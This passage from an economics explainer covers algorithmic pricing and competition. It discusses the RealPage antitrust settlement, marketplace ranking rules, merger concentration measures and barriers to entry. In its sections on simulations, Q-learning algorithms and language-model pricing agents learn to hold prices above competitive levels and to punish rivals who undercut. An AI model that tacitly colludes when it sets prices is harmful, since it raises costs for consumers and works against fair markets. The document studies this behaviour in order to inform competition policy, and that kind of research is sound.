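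The monopoly claim therefore depended heavily on the claim about data sharing. Pooling the data, if illegal, gave RealPage an advantage in winning customers that law-abiding competitors couldn't copy. But if pooling was legal, the feedback loop would be hard to distinguish from the success of a product that landlords preferred.

The two sides settled in November 2025, without a trial to decide which was right. The settlement includes no financial penalty and no admission of wrongdoing, according to Multifamily Executive's *RealPage, DOJ Reach Settlement Over Revenue Management Software*. Once the court enters it, the federal case against RealPage ends, including the monopoly claim. States had sued alongside the federal government, and RealPage argued that the settlement made their antitrust claims moot. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the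 states asked the court to reject this argument.

The settlement is meant to weaken the feedback loop by restricting data. RealPage's software generally may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and don't come from a current lease. The Department of Justice expects this to make it easier to compete for rival software that never used confidential data.

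These limits remove RealPage's knowledge of what was happening in a neighbourhood that week, which was the part of its advantage likely to last. RealPage keeps a long history of old leases, but a competitor should be able to catch up more easily there because more data brings diminishing returns. A new provider still needs clients before it has any history to learn from, and the main terms don't require RealPage to share its records or sell LRO.

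### When the marketplace sets the price

An online marketplace that offers its sellers a pricing tool is also a provider. It may set prices for a large share of everything sold on its site, with no rival provider. Its incentives differ from those of a company that licenses software, mainly because it earns money differently.

A marketplace that takes a percentage of sales would choose the price that maximises revenue, which is 50 in the invented market. Whether that price helps or hurts customers depends on the sellers' costs.

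| Cost per unit | Competitive price | Revenue-maximising price | Joint-profit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.33 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | 62.50 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 70 |

If the product costs nothing to supply, as with many digital goods, the best price for the marketplace is the one a cartel would choose. If each unit costs more than 25, the best price for the marketplace is below the competitive level, and sellers would have good reason to ignore its advice.

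Marketplaces also need buyers to come back. Suppose that a marketplace takes 15% of sales and that a unit costs 10. If it considered only today's commission, it would choose a price of 50. If it expects every dollar that buyers save, compared with the most they would have paid, to bring in 5 cents of future business, its best price falls to 40, the competitive benchmark. A marketplace that is still competing for buyers may therefore keep prices low, and raise them later when buyers have no alternative. A company that licenses software to landlords has no direct relationship with tenants and doesn't need to attract them.

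Marketplaces can influence prices without setting them, because they decide which products customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, asked whether a marketplace could use this power to break up collusion. Under their simplest rule, the marketplace shows customers only the cheapest products.

Suppose ten equal sellers offer slightly different products. If they compete, the rule drives prices down to cost, since a seller that isn't among the cheapest sells nothing. Customers lose some variety but gain overall as long as they see at least four of the ten products. If the sellers collude successfully, the rule makes customers worse off, because the high price they all charge falls only a little and customers have fewer products to choose from. With ten sellers, full collusion can survive the rule if firms value a dollar earned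 next period at more than 90 cents today. Firms using fast algorithms would easily meet this condition, because the next period may be only minutes away.

Johnson and colleagues therefore designed a second rule that continues to reward a seller in later periods after it cuts its price. The seller keeps its prominent position unless it raises its price again or a competitor undercuts it by more than a set margin. Other sellers then find it hard to punish a price cut, so the threat of punishment no longer holds a cartel together. In theory, collusion becomes impossible even among extremely patient firms.

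They tested both rules on simple self-learning pricing algorithms. The first lowered prices but didn't always leave customers better off. The second lowered them much further and in some cases increased consumer surplus by more than 75%. These were simulations, and real sellers might get around such a rule, for example by lowering quality along with price.

A marketplace's incentive to adopt either rule depends on how it earns money. One that charges a fixed fee per sale gains from lower prices because they usually increase sales, but one that takes a percentage of revenue may earn less when prices fall. A marketplace could also use the same control over what customers see to keep prices high, by hiding sellers that reject its recommendations. This would punish sellers more severely than any software licensor can, since a landlord who loses access to RealPage can still advertise apartments.

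### Counting algorithms in merger review

When two companies merge, competition authorities compare the HHI before and after. Suppose one provider sets prices for six of the ten equal-sized sellers, a second sets prices for two, and the last two sellers write their own software. If the two providers merge, the ownership HHI of the sellers' market stays at 1,000, but the provider HHI rises from 4,200 to 6,600. If both providers had already been coordinating their own clients, the merged company could raise the price for the larger group from 47 to about 51.

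RealPage's purchase of LRO was a merger of this kind. RealPage announced the $300 million deal in February 2017, and the Department of Justice delayed it for a review, then cleared it late in the year, according to HousingWire's *RealPage completes $300 million acquisition of Lease Rent Options*. RealPage's YieldStar then became the main program used by large landlords in many cities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. RealPage says its products worked in much the same way when the government sued as when the government approved the deal.

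The deal would have looked small or large depending on how the reviewers defined the market. RealPage estimated at the time that less than 10% of the rental market used data-driven pricing, so if the market included pricing by hand, two minor companies were merging. If it included only apartment pricing software, the leader was buying its main competitor. By 2025 the government was arguing in court that the market was limited to software, while RealPage argued that it included pricing by hand.

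The evidence that the merger raised rents is weak, because Calder-Wang and Kim's conduct test was inconclusive about whether users of the two programs fully coordinated. The merger more clearly hurt landlords by leaving them one fewer program to switch to, which could make it easier for a provider to sustain its markup.

Shared algorithms also change how much a merger between sellers affects competition. If two of the ten sellers merge, the ownership HHI rises by 200, to 1,200, which would normally raise little concern. If both use the same algorithm and it maximises joint profit, the merger changes almost nothing, because they had already stopped competing. But if a client buys a seller that wrote its own software and moves it onto the shared algorithm, the algorithm's share rises from 60% to 70%. The provider HHI then rises by 1,200, from 4,000 to 5,200, which is six times the rise in the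 ownership HHI.

An authority that treated every shared algorithm as common ownership would block harmless deals, because the clients of many providers may still compete as hard as before. Eschenbaum's estimate of λ near 1 supports treating the two alike for Australian batteries, but not for online sellers who can set their repricing software to undercut one another. Provider shares would work better as a reason to investigate than as grounds for presuming harm. Investigators could then ask whether the software pools competitors' data, whether clients can and do override it, and whose profits it maximises, none of which they can learn from an index. To calculate the shares, the authority would first need merging companies to disclose which pricing software they use, and providers to disclose how much of each local market they price.

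## Whether rival algorithms and rival AI models restore competition

If one shared algorithm can soften competition, a natural remedy is for sellers to buy their software from different companies, each of which would try to win sales for its own clients. In the invented market, a provider can't sustain any markup when its rivals offer equally good forecasts, assuming that the providers compete with one another.

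### Four hubs instead of one

Ezrachi and Stucke challenge this assumption in *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment*. They imagine four providers that each set prices for 25,000 petrol stations in the north-eastern United States. A large city has too many independent stations for their owners to collude tacitly, but four providers might manage it. The argument has four premises:

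1. Each provider keeps its own clients from undercutting one another.
2. Each can see what the others recommend, because it observes prices as they change and knows which stations use which provider.
3. Each can retaliate. If one provider cuts prices, the other three can undercut its clients while charging more in other towns.
4. Each does better when prices are high, because low prices erode its clients' profits and their willingness to pay for the software.

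The providers would not have to agree on anything, so they would generally break no law.

Suppose the invented market has many small sellers and four equal providers. If each provider maximises its own clients' combined profit and competes with the other three, the price is about 42.70. If the four collude, it is 55. A provider that cheats does best by cutting its clients' price to about 45.40, which raises each client's profit from 2,025 to 2,188 until the others respond. If the others then compete permanently, each client's profit falls to 1,874. Cheating is unprofitable if a dollar of next period's profit is worth at least 52 cents today. The figure for a single seller was 53 cents, so letting four providers set prices barely changes the incentive to cheat. But it means that four well-informed companies, rather than thousands of sellers, have to keep to the high price.

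The main objection is that providers compete for clients by offering each of them more profit. When every other seller charges 55, a provider can offer one seller an algorithm that charges 43.75 and raises that seller's profit from 2,025 to 2,278. The seller would pay up to 253 per period for the algorithm. In a market of 1,000 sellers, this price cut would lower the average price by about a cent, and the other providers might never notice.

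Ezrachi and Stucke acknowledge this pressure but expect it not to last where providers can see one another's recommendations. That is plausible for petrol stations but less so for apartments, unless the providers share data about private discounts. The District of Columbia's attorney general has alleged that RealPage took in private data from its competitor Yardi's systems.

The premises about retaliation and incentives are weaker. Retaliation costs the provider's own clients money, and a station owner in Boston has little reason to accept a loss so that the provider can punish a rival in Philadelphia. A provider that charges a flat fee gains from high prices only if they make its software worth more to clients, and in Harrington's model a markup lowers the software's value to them.

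Ezrachi and Stucke find support in the German petrol market, where several companies sold pricing software and margins rose when neighbouring stations had all adopted such software. They also cite a 2021 study of Bol.com, an online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium whose sellers used at least six repricing services. For products with three to five sellers, the most prominently displayed price rose by less than 0.5% when one seller used such a service, and by more when two did.

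Neither study shows that the software companies colluded, because software that quickly matches price cuts could have the same effect no matter who supplied it. Economists do know who used which software for American apartments and Australian batteries. In both cases, they found signs of coordination among clients of the same provider, but no clear sign of it between clients of different providers.

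### Algorithms that learn not to undercut

Tacit collusion among providers is more likely if separate algorithms can learn, without instructions, that undercutting is unprofitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran an influential test of this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that worked well.

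Two simulated firms sold similar products, and each could choose from 15 prices. Each firm's algorithm kept a table with a row for every pair of prices the firms might have charged in the last period and a column for every price it could charge next. That made 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate of the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the algorithm revised the cell it had just used:

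new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the next row)

The learning rate, α, was 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ, the value today of a dollar of next period's profit, was 0.95. Suppose that in the invented market a cell holds 40,000, the firm earns 2,025 and the best value in the next row is also 40,000. The cell's new value is 40,003.75. Learning is slow because each period changes only one cell, and often only slightly. The algorithms also start by choosing prices at random and do so less often over time.

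The researchers measured the result by the profit gain:

profit gain = (profit earned − competitive profit) / (maximum joint profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% under competition and 100% under perfect collusion. It averaged 85% in the main experiment. In the invented market, the same gain would mean a profit of 1,991, compared with 1,800 under competition and 2,025 at the joint-profit price.

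High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. If both firms had been charging 1.78, for example, the other algorithm responded by cutting its price by about 13%. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the cheating firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Algorithms that had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't punish a cut, made only modest profit gains.

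The profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, and to less than 60% when one firm entered and left the market at random. When the researchers split up pairs that had learned to collude and matched each algorithm with a new partner, the gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The algorithms had mostly learned how to collude with one particular partner. Calvano and colleagues left open what would happen if firms used different kinds of algorithm.

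### Late profits and better alternatives

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that these results are no cause for alarm. For a firm that values next period's dollar at 95 cents, all profits after period 165 together make up less than 0.1% of the present value of its profits. The algorithms took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and for the first 165 they chose prices almost entirely at random. Random pricing still earned more than the competitive profit, but only because most of the 15 available prices were above the competitive price. When the available prices were spread evenly around the competitive price, random pricing earned 22% less than the competitive profit.

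They also dispute the evidence of punishment, because non-collusive strategies can produce the same price cut and recovery. In a simplified version with only two prices, many of the high-price outcomes involved no reward-and-punishment strategy.

Their third criticism is the most relevant to rival providers. They matched Q-learning against Exp3, a well-known algorithm that ignores the rival's price. Exp3 keeps a running score for each price it can charge and chooses high-scoring prices more often. The table shows a firm's profit gain when it values a dollar earned next period at 99.99 cents today.

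| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses Q-learning | 49% | 26% |
| Firm uses Exp3 | 62% | 37% |

All four figures are positive because the range of available prices is high, but the differences between them still matter. A firm earns more with Exp3 whatever its rival uses, but if both firms switch to it, both earn less than if neither had. Competition between software companies could therefore drive out an algorithm that keeps prices high, provided sellers can tell which software earns them more.

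Different algorithms also mostly compete when products are identical and the cheapest seller wins every customer. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairs, including each against itself. After 10 million periods, 25 pairs had reached roughly competitive prices. The UCB algorithm, which favours prices it has little data on, stayed near the highest permitted price when it played itself, but reached roughly competitive prices against five of the six other algorithms.

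### Faster learning

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) addressed the problem of learning time by replacing Q-learning with soft actor-critic, a more modern method. Soft actor-critic uses neural networks, so what it learns about one price also changes its estimates for similar prices. In 100 simulations of the same two-firm market, the algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. If prices change every hour, that is about six years instead of more than a century.

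The profit gain was also much smaller, about 30% on average. Firms choosing at random from the same range of prices would have gained about 40%.

Frick then tested whether each firm could have profited from a one-period price cut. In 36% of these tests, the rival's punishment would have made the cut unprofitable. Frick's abstract describes this as 36% of simulations, but Frick tested each firm separately, so a cut would have been unprofitable for both firms in at most 36% of simulations. Nor does this result prove collusion, because after 10,000 periods cuts were unprofitable in 41% of tests even though prices were still close to competitive and a firm had little to gain by cutting them.

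In the other 64% of tests the cut was profitable, but typically by only hundredths of a percent, so a real firm might not make it. With three firms, the average profit gain was about 25%. With four, the algorithms needed about 100,000 periods before punishment deterred a sizeable share of cuts. Another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, reached gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, but only by always charging high prices, which a rival could easily exploit. The same method usually moved towards competitive prices in Bichler and colleagues' experiments, so the result depends heavily on the set-up.

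### Markets with one language model or several

A firm can also give its sales history to a general language model and ask it to choose a price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions two early examples. Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop, and Delta Air Lines announced that it was using generative AI to set some domestic fares. Such uses are too recent to have produced much public data, so the evidence comes from simulations.

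In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) compared markets where every firm used the same model with markets that mixed models from different companies. Each market had four firms selling similar products for 200 periods. A model set each firm's price after reading the results of the last 20 periods, its own brief notes and a short instruction to maximise long-run profit. The models could not communicate, and the instruction did not mention coordination or competitors' strategies.

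Lee used the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at the minimum, and ran each combination 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the joint-profit price was 2.05.

| Models in the market | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled on stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
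| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Claude markets settled within 15 periods, so the criticism about learning time doesn't apply here. Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in same-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. In markets with two Gemini firms and two Claude firms, customers were about as badly off as under a cartel.

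The market with one of each model was much more competitive, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. It was the only mixed market that differed clearly from the same-model markets for the models it combined, though that result depended on which statistical test Lee used.

Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of firms chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs using models from two companies colluded about as much as pairs using the same model.

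Other differences between sellers may matter more than the brand of model. Keppo and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and found that two sellers told to maximise long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one seller's instructions covered only the short term, to 7% when one seller had less data on its competitor's past prices, and to 2–8% when one seller used a Q-learning algorithm instead. Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one left the markup at 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Adding sellers reduced the markup only when there were at least four. It was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

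Sellers' freedom to switch models could also restore competition. In Lee's experiment, when two Gemini firms faced two DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. The Gemini firms seldom responded to being undercut once prices had settled, so they had a profit gain of only 59%, compared with 87% for the DeepSeek firms. A seller using Gemini would have reason to try DeepSeek, but if every seller switched, the profit gain would fall to 24%. Switching doesn't always have this effect. Claude firms earned slightly more than Gemini firms when the two competed, but a market of four Claude firms still had a profit gain of 79%.

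### A shared habit without a pricing product

A few general AI companies could become a common source of firms' pricing behaviour without selling any pricing software. In Lee's experiment, Gemini firms opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude firms at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Nobody had told the firms to choose these prices, and they had no data from one another, only the same model and instructions.

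Firms can behave alike without maximising their joint profit. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the firms kept their prices at 3.00, far above the joint-profit price, which is what a cartel that knew its customers' demand would charge. Each firm earned less than half the competitive profit, yet in their notes the firms described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. GPT firms also drifted above the joint-profit price, but they hardly mentioned cooperation in their notes.

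A shared habit of this kind could mislead a conduct test. Suppose every firm in the invented market charges 75. Each sells 25 units and earns 1,625, less than the 1,800 it would earn by competing. An economist who assumed the firms were competing would infer a cost of 62.50 per unit, and one who assumed they were maximising joint profit would infer 50. The true cost is 10, so both assumptions are wrong.

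The models in Lee's markets also rarely punished undercutting. After period 30, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude 18%. High prices lasted partly because the models had stopped adjusting them, so tacit collusion does not fully explain the result.

A general AI company also has less reason than a pricing provider to design its model to produce high prices. It typically charges for use of the model and may not know which of its customers compete. But a change to the model could still shift many sellers' prices together.

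How much sellers' prices converge will depend on how each seller uses the model. Lee gave every firm the same instructions, whereas real sellers write their own and have different costs. Bichler and colleagues found that the set-up can matter as much as the model. When language models were given all past prices and set a new price every period, they kept prices high against copies of themselves. When they were given only a summary of their own past profits and updated their pricing plan every 25 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level.

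Mixing set-ups didn't always restore competition either. In some markets, one agent kept returning to a high price while the other learned to charge a little less, and both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues therefore warn competition authorities that inspecting a seller's model and instructions is not enough. An authority would also need to know what data the model receives, how often it sets prices and what kind of competitor it faces.

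## Whether pricing algorithms keep new firms out or help them in

If new firms can enter a market easily, a shared algorithm may not keep prices up for long, because a new firm can win customers by charging less.

### What a newcomer does to a high price

Suppose the invented market has ten firms, and each pays 1,750 per period in rent and other fixed costs. An eleventh firm would draw on the same customers, so each firm would sell ten elevenths of what it would sell with ten firms in the market. At the competitive price of 40, the ten firms each earn 1,800 before fixed costs. Entry would reduce that to 1,636, which doesn't cover the 1,750, so nobody enters.

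If all ten firms follow a shared algorithm that charges the joint-profit price of 55, entry becomes worthwhile. The table shows profits before fixed costs, assuming the ten firms keep using the algorithm and it adjusts their price after entry.

| | Price of the original ten | Newcomer's price | Profit of each original firm | Profit of each newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 55 | – | 2,025 | – |
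| One newcomer with the same algorithm | 55 | 55 | 1,841 | 1,841 |
| One newcomer that prices independently | 52.91 | 43.23 | 1,799 | 2,007 |
| Two newcomers that price independently | 51.33 | 42.63 | 1,622 | 1,775 |

If two independent firms entered, the original firms could not cover their fixed costs, so the pricing arrangement couldn't last. The classic objection to worrying about cartels, that new entrants undermine them, holds in this case.

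If the newcomer adopts the same algorithm, entry doesn't help customers, who go on paying 55. The newcomer's fixed costs of 1,750 use up most of the 2,250 in profit that the ten firms had gained by colluding.

A new firm also cares more about the price after it enters than the price before. If it expects existing firms to cut their prices to 40 as soon as it opens, today's price of 55 won't attract it.

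### Scarce sites and slow construction

An online seller can list a new product in a day, but a block of apartments takes years to plan and build. Landlords who coordinate could therefore keep rents high for a long time before new buildings compete with theirs.

Where land or licences are scarce, a newcomer may have to buy an existing business, and the purchase price will include the value of the collusion. In the invented market, charging 55 instead of 40 adds 225 to each firm's profit per period, which is worth 2,250 to a buyer who values next period's dollar at 90 cents. The purchase doesn't add a competitor to the market, and the new owner needs high prices to recover what it paid.

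New capacity can also use the same software as existing capacity. The 20 largest apartment managers in Calder-Wang and Kim's data had all adopted pricing software by 2019. A new building that hires one of them adds apartments, which should put some downward pressure on rents, but it may not add an independent competitor. Similarly, the many batteries waiting to connect to Australia's grid will reduce the market shares of Tesla and Fluence only if the batteries' owners choose other software.

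### Recruiting a newcomer or refusing to serve it

A provider that acts for a cartel should want to recruit newcomers. In the table, the original ten firms together earn about 417 more per period if the newcomer joins than if it prices independently, while the newcomer earns 166 less. A discount or payment to the newcomer of between 166 and about 417 per period would therefore leave everyone in the arrangement better off.

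The provider could instead refuse to serve the newcomer, hoping that the lack of good forecasts would keep it out of the market, but this threat is weak. In Harrington's model of collusion, when the average price is the highest that clients will accept, a firm does just as well without the software. At lower average prices the software is worth something, but a provider with no rivals would charge a fee equal to the whole benefit, so the newcomer would lose nothing by being refused. Refusal could deter entry only if the newcomer could otherwise have bought the software for less than it was worth.

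Neither practice seems to be documented for newcomers specifically. RealPage tried to recruit competitors with its sales talk about a rising tide, but most landlords who heard it were presumably already in the market.

### Simulated entry

In most simulations of self-learning pricing algorithms, the number of firms never changes. Calvano and colleagues ran a variant of their Q-learning experiment in which one firm entered and left at random. In each period it had a 0.1% chance of entering if it was out, or of leaving if it was in, so each stay lasted 1,000 periods on average. In another version the chance was 0.01% and the average stay was 10,000 periods. They tried this with three firms and with two, in which case the market alternated between one seller and two.

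The average profit gain fell from 85% to less than 60%. Punishments became mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. All the algorithms were doing the best they could against each other in fewer than 10% of runs. Calvano and colleagues found that this hindered collusion more than any other change they made to the market, partly because the algorithms had more situations to learn about. But a gain of 60% in the invented market would still mean a profit of 1,935, compared with 1,800 under competition.

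The experiment differs from real entry in two ways. The third firm entered at random rather than in response to high profits, and the other firms' algorithms had many chances to learn how to price when it was present. With a 0.1% chance of entering or leaving each period, it would arrive about 250 times in 500,000 periods of learning. The initial drop to about 20% when algorithms were paired with new partners may be a better guide to a newcomer's immediate effect.

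Language models responded more strongly to a third seller. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to avoid anything that undermined profitability. By the end they charged 1.73 on average. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that would maximise their joint profit was 1.93. Garra then added a seller that chose its price at random from a range centred on 1.47. The two models' average price fell to about 1.33, below the competitive price of 1.38 for three sellers. This happened in all seven runs.

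The fall in the competitive price accounts for less than a quarter of that fall, so the newcomer seems to have disrupted the models' behaviour as well as adding ordinary competition. Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from one model and few runs. The third seller also wasn't trying to make money, and a real firm that priced at random might not survive long enough to have this effect.

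### What a newcomer can rent

Algorithms lower barriers to entry when they are widely available and raise them when only a few firms have access, according to *A General Framework for Analyzing the Effects of Algorithms on Optimal Competition* (Gal and Padilla, 2024). Software can collect and clean data cheaply and reduce the amount of data a firm needs. It can also help a new firm get a loan that a bank would otherwise refuse.

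The cost of developing software favours large firms. Suppose demand (*a*) alternates between 130 and 70 and every established firm forecasts it accurately. A shop with equally good forecasts earns 2,000 per period, and one without them earns 1,800. If comparable software costs 1,000 per period to build and run, a chain with shops in 20 towns gains 4,000 from it, while a newcomer with one shop gains only 200.

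Off-the-shelf software removes this disadvantage. If a provider charges 100 per shop, the newcomer sets prices as well as the chain does and keeps half of the 200 gain. The newcomer's gain depends on competition among providers, because a provider with no rivals could charge the full 200 and leave the newcomer no better off than without forecasts.

General language models may make entry easier still. As Garra notes, they don't need costly training for each market, so a new shop can use the same model as a national chain. The shop will have a shorter record of its competitors' prices, but that could make collusion harder, as unequal data did in Keppo and colleagues' simulations.

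Another worry is that an established firm sells more, learns more from its sales, sets better prices and so sells more again. But better prices don't necessarily increase sales. In the invented market, suppose a firm uses forecasts to charge 47.50 when demand is strong and 32.50 when it is weak, while its rivals charge 40. It sells 75 and 45 units, an average of 60, which is the same as a firm that always charges 40. The firm earns more money by using forecasts, but it doesn't sell more, so it gains no extra data.

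The loop is more plausible when data improve what customers get. Gal and Padilla give the example of an Amazon algorithm that predicts what people in an area will buy and moves those items to a nearby distribution centre before anyone orders them. A competitor that can't deliver as quickly at a similar cost will find it harder to enter, whatever pricing software it uses.

A new firm also has no customer records of its own, and it can't license them. This matters most when firms charge each customer a different price.

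### When only the established firm can personalise prices

Esteves and Carballo-Cruz (2021), in *Can data openness unlock competition when the incumbent has exclusive data access*, model an established firm that learns about customers by selling to them. As an illustration with dollar amounts, suppose 1,000 customers are spread evenly along a road, with the established firm at one end and a possible newcomer at the other. The road can also stand for tastes, so that customers near one end prefer that firm's product. Customers who live next to a seller value its product at $30, and this value falls with distance by up to $10. Neither firm has any production costs.

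In the first period, the established firm is the only seller. It charges everyone the same price and learns exactly where each buyer lives. In the second period, the newcomer sees how many customers the established firm has data on and decides whether to pay a one-off cost to enter. If it enters, the two firms set prices.

If neither firm can personalise its prices, both charge $10 and each sells to half the customers. The newcomer earns $5,000, so it enters if entry costs no more than that.

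If the established firm can personalise prices, it charges each customer the most it can without losing them to the newcomer. When the newcomer charges $5, the established firm can charge $15 to the customer next door and $5 to a customer halfway along the road. Three quarters of the way along, it has to offer the product for nothing. The newcomer therefore wins only the last quarter of the road, and earns 250 × $5 = $1,250. No other price would earn it more. At $6 it would sell to 200 customers and earn $1,200, and at $10 it would sell to nobody.

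Entry that costs between $1,250 and $5,000 is therefore profitable if the established firm has to charge everyone the same price, but unprofitable if it can personalise prices. When entry costs more than $1,250, the established firm collects enough data to keep the entrant out by doing what a monopolist would do anyway, so it doesn't have to sacrifice any profit.

Esteves and Carballo-Cruz compare two remedies. The first forces the established firm to share its data so that both firms can personalise prices, and each then earns $2,500 after entry. The second bans personalised prices. The table shows consumer surplus over the two periods.

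| Cost of entry | Only the established firm personalises | Data shared | Personalised prices banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,250 | Entry, $25,000 | Entry, $27,500 | Entry, $22,500 |
| $1,250–2,500 | No entry, $5,000 | Entry, $27,500 | Entry, $22,500 |
| $2,500–5,000 | No entry, $5,000 | No entry, $5,000 | Entry, $22,500 |
| Over $5,000 | No entry, $5,000 | No entry, $5,000 | No entry, $10,000 |

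Sharing the data is best for customers when entry is fairly cheap. When entry costs more than $2,500, sharing doesn't help, because two firms that both know every customer compete too hard for the newcomer to recover its costs. A ban works at those costs, but it makes customers worse off when the newcomer would have entered anyway. Most customers gain when a firm competes for each of them, even if those living closest to the established firm pay more.

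An established firm that can't prevent entry may prefer to know less about its customers. If customers value the product at up to $18 instead of $30 and entry is cheap, the firm does best to serve only 69% of them in the first period, while a monopolist facing no threat of entry would serve 93%. Serving fewer customers gives the firm less data, so it will compete less fiercely later, and the newcomer responds by charging more.

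The barrier in this model is as strong as it could be, because the established firm knows its customers perfectly, while the newcomer knows nothing about them and can't buy data elsewhere. Real firms have rougher data, which would leave a newcomer more room. Customers in the model also don't anticipate that buying now will affect the prices they see later. As for the remedies, Esteves and Carballo-Cruz point out that a firm could evade a ban by advertising one price and sending secret discounts. They assume the established firm has already collected its data when it is ordered to share it, so they don't test whether the prospect of sharing would discourage it from collecting any.

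### When every firm can personalise prices

*Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about entry by assuming that all firms, including newcomers, know each customer's tastes. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and a customer values the best existing product at $30 and a newcomer's at $36. The existing firm will cut its price to $10 to try to keep the sale. The newcomer can then charge $16 and make $6, which is how much more the customer values its product. If the customer valued the newcomer's product at only $28, the newcomer would make no sale and add no value.

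The newcomer's total profit therefore equals the total value it adds. It enters if this profit is more than the cost of entry, which is also when society gains from its entry. Rhodes and Zhou conclude that personalised pricing leads to the efficient amount of entry, provided that a new firm doesn't change how much customers value the existing products.

The same logic explains the thresholds on the road. A second firm saves the average customer $2.50 in distance, so it adds $2,500 of value. With shared data it earns $2,500, so it enters whenever entry costs less than the value it adds. If only the established firm can personalise prices, the newcomer earns $1,250 and stays out when entry costs between $1,250 and $2,500, even though its entry would add more value than it costs. If neither firm can personalise, the newcomer earns $5,000, because it takes many of its customers from the other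 firm and charges them well above cost. It will then enter even if entry costs $4,000, which is more than the value it adds. Esteves and Carballo-Cruz's own figures for this case show that a ban on personalised prices lowers total welfare once the cost of entry is counted, because the firms together lose more than customers gain, although the paper says that the ban raises total welfare in this range.

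Efficient entry can mean fewer firms. Rhodes and Zhou find that, when every customer buys from some firm, uniform prices attract too many firms and personalised prices attract fewer. Customers are still better off with personalised prices, because free entry eliminates the firms' profits and the whole gain goes to customers. This last step treats the number of firms as if it could be a fraction. If a market has room for only one firm under either kind of pricing, personalised prices let that firm charge each customer the most they are willing to pay.

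The result may also change if firms have to buy their data. Abrardi, Cambini and colleagues (2024), in *User Data and Endogenous Entry in Online Markets*, model a broker that sells customer data to competing firms and chooses how much to sell to each. They too find that personalised prices reduce excessive entry, but in their model the competition lost by having fewer firms outweighs the stronger competition among those that remain.

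Rhodes and Zhou also consider unequal access to data, holding the number of firms fixed. When production costs are low and most people buy, customers can be worse off if only some firms personalise prices than if all or none do. A firm with data can win customers who prefer a competitor's product by offering them a very low price. More people then end up with a product they like less, while the firms divide customers between them more profitably. When costs are high and few people buy, each firm is close to a monopolist, and customers do worse as the number of firms able to personalise prices rises.

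In Esteves and Carballo-Cruz's model, by contrast, unequal access to data is better for customers than a ban on personalised pricing, as long as the newcomer enters. The results differ because Esteves and Carballo-Cruz assume that tastes are spread evenly. In Rhodes and Zhou's examples, more customers are nearly indifferent between products, so uniform prices are already low and customers have less to gain from personal offers. Both models support sharing data where most people buy and entry is cheap. Their results differ more on whether to stop a data-rich firm from personalising prices when it can't be made to share.

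### Little evidence from real markets

Economists have hardly tested any of this in the field. There seems to be no study of whether more or fewer firms enter a market after established firms adopt pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research, cites German petrol stations as a real-world case, but that finding is about margins and doesn't show whether the higher margins attracted new stations.

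A study of whether pricing algorithms keep new firms out or help them in would need to measure margins as well as entry, and record which software each newcomer used, because the same change in entry could have different causes. Entry might rise because collusion had made a market more profitable, or because cheap software had made it easier to start a business. It might fall because newcomers lacked data, or because better pricing had made competition fiercer. Germany would be a good place to start, because its public database of petrol prices should show when a new station opens.

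## Limit pricing and the automated threat to respond to entry

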